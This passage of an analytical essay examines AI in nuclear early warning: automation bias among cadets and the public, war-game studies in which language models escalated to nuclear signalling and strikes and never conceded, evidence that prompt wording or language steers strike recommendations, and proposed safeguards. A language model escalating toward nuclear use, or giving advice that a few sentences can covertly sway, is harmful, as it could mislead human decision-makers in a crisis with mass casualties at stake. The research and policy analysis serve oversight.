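Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time, and the person accepts 18% of its wrong answers (*b*) and overrules 2% of its correct ones (*r*). The final decision is then wrong about 2.2% of the time, with 0.18% from accepting wrong answers and 1.98% from overruling correct ones. Someone who would be wrong 5% of the time without help makes fewer mistakes with the machine, despite automation bias.

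This supports the case for AI, but it counts every mistake equally. For a country with submarines at sea, accepting a false alarm is far worse than dismissing a real one, so *b* matters much more in nuclear warning than its small share of the total suggests.

Horowitz and Kahn measured how people respond to such advice by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

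In a study of 9,000 people, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of officers, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching errors. The evidence about experts is thin, however, because only 25 participants answered the study's questions about AI correctly.

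In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person judged ten aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Kahn and colleagues compared errors on the easier half, where a careful participant could see the right answer.

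The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those are percentages of all these trials, including the ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, adjusted for differences such as age and sex.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These rates probably overstate algorithm aversion, because they count everyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easy trial with AI advice were counted. They therefore seem to include many cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

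The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but the study cannot show that their training caused it, because cadets also differ from the public in other ways and fewer than half of those invited took part. The cadets are years away from commanding a warning centre, and misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no consequences.

The design may also make automation bias look rarer than it would be in a warning centre. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a warning officer usually starts from data that computers have already processed. The experiment did not test errors of omission, such as missing an attack because the system gave no alert.

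Cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%). This difference is sensible if the description is accurate, but Petrov's screen rated the reliability of a false alarm as "highest". Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew whose warning program had been right for ten years would have had very little practice in doubting it.

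### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models handle a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play invented countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. According to Elbaum and Panter, each simulation had eight countries, which chose from 27 actions, and all five models were prone to sudden escalation, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. These models are now old, and the study matters mainly because others have built on its design.

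In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game of each model against itself. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides chose at the same time.

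The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with another up to three steps higher.

Each model played 12 games against the other two and one against itself. The game against itself counts twice, once for each side, so the table gives the share of 14 games in which the model reached each level.

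| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Press reports have confused nuclear signals with nuclear strikes when quoting Payne's figure of 95%. In his account of how the games escalated, 95% is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, which can mean as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". Payne added to the confusion by later writing that 95% of games also saw "tactical nuclear use (450+)". A limited nuclear strike scores 450, but threats to destroy cities score 850 and 950, so this category includes some models that made a threat without firing anything. Neither figure is the share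 of games that included a nuclear strike.

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which its instructions said the enemy was about to attack. The other two cases resulted from the accident rule, after GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, its median peak was 175, which means moving tactical weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. In games that ended on a set turn, its median peak was 900 and it won 75% of them. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly.

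The rules probably explain part of this. A side gained territory by choosing a more aggressive action than its opponent, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Nobody ran the same games with people, so it is hard to know how much of the aggression was specific to the models. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

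Even a much larger tournament would be weak evidence of how a leader would use a model's advice. Payne's models were told to win, and nobody could overrule them. A president can ignore a recommendation, ask a general what is wrong with it or telephone the other side, and knows that the deaths would be real. A model that orders a strike when it plays a ruthless premier may give cautious advice when an officer asks it to list the risks. But a model adviser can also do harm without recommending a strike, in ways Payne's games could not detect, for instance by describing an ambiguous radar track as a missile.

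Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation, and eight models recommended what a real country should do. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend avoiding escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Two Chinese models were at the extremes. ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its answers, the lowest rate. GLM did so in 23%, the highest, though nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended avoiding escalation most often.

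How much the advice varies may matter more than its average. The researchers put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation. The advice also varied by country, with seven of the eight models choosing nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models more likely to choose nuclear options.

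Even the language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models chose the final move in a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, with everything else kept the same. The test used a game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching nuclear weapons.

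Elbaum and Panter think this sensitivity can be used to reduce escalation. They reran a version of the 2024 war game with one small model and tried simple changes, with ten simulations for each. Telling the model to think about ways to reduce tension cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

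Their results show that the aggressive behaviour is not fixed. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice. And if a few sentences can make a model calmer, others can make it more aggressive, and a frightened officer might write them without noticing, by describing a crisis as he saw it.

### Safeguards around the decision

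Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Each government could also adopt the following measures without waiting for a rival or a treaty.

Williams recommends fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent checks of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams wants new reviews to question older assumptions, such as that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately.

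Reviewers could trace every item in a president's briefing back to its source and mark each point at which a learning system had changed it. They could feed the system corrupted messages like those of June 1980 and see who noticed. They could also switch the AI off and check whether the crew could still do its job. A review every few years would not be enough, because suppliers update their models much more often. The military would also need to repeat the most important tests after each update.

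A second safeguard is a warning channel that uses no AI. Separate computers that follow fixed rules would display data from at least one satellite system and one radar system to an officer on a separate screen. Commanders could use AI alongside this channel but could not start a launch conference based on AI output alone.

Requiring both the AI and the older channel to detect an attack increases the chance of missing a real one. If the AI detects 99% of attacks and the older channel 95%, and their misses are unrelated, both will detect only about 94%. That is a small drawback for a country that can retaliate after an attack has landed, but a much larger one for a country that fears losing its weapons. Officers would also have to keep practising with the older equipment, or they might lack the skill to judge what was on the separate screen.

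Training can make people more willing to reject a machine's advice. Crews could do regular exercises in which the AI gives wrong advice with high confidence, so that they see more errors than they would in normal service. The exercises should also include cases in which the AI is right and the crew is tempted to overrule it, since the aim is better judgement rather than general distrust. The exercises would need to run on computers with no connection to the live system, to avoid a repeat of the 1979 false alarm.

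An even simpler measure would be for officers to record their own assessment before seeing the software's conclusion, as the cadets did in the West Point experiment. This would take a little time, but it would give each officer an independent opinion to defend and leave a record of how often people changed their minds.

Similar rules could apply to options. A briefing could identify any option that software had drafted or ranked, and always list waiting as an option. It could also show the answers the model gave when staff asked it the same question five times. Plans written in peacetime are easier to control, because lawyers and officers have months to examine them. The greatest danger is a new plan that a model drafts during a crisis, when nobody has time to read it properly.

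More time would make all these measures work better. A government could require that the leader get any minutes that software saves, and could check in exercises whether this happens. It could go further and stop planning to launch before incoming missiles land. Officers could then spend hours examining a suspicious warning, and a leader would have little reason to trust a machine just because it was quick. This safeguard would help whether supporters or critics are right about AI, but it requires confidence that enough weapons and commanders would survive a first strike.

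### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would put crews of serving warning officers in a realistic copy of their command centre, some with AI and some without, and give them all the same simulated mix of attacks, harmless events and deceptive signals. Supporters would have a strong case if the crews with AI accepted fewer false alarms without missing more attacks, including when the AI was wrong. If those crews did better on average but accepted more false alarms when the AI failed, critics would be right to doubt that the person was an effective safeguard.

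Governments could check for shared errors by running sensor records they already have through both the new software and the older channel, then counting how often both gave a false alarm at the same moment. If this happened barely more often than it would by chance, there would be much less reason to fear that AI makes the two channels fail together.

Exercises with real decision-makers, such as former presidents or cabinet members, could test supporters' claim that AI gives leaders more time. The claim would hold if a faster assessment left participants longer to discuss the response, but not if staff held the whole conference earlier and the discussion got no longer, even if the software worked well.

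To test language models as advisers, researchers could randomly assign experienced officials to handle a simulated crisis with or without a model's help. They could secretly make some models more aggressive and measure how much the officials' decisions changed. Little change would suggest that people treat the advice as one opinion among many. A large change would mean that whoever writes the model's instructions has some influence over the launch decision, even though a person still makes it.

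It will be harder to learn whether AI makes an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces look feasible. Navies and air forces can test how well software finds their own submarines and mobile launchers, but they would keep the results secret, and a rival's crews may hide in other ways. The public could learn more about where AI is in use if STRATCOM stated whether any learning system contributes to the attack assessments or strike options that reach the president. It could do this without describing how the system works. If STRATCOM said that none does, most of this dispute would still be about the future.
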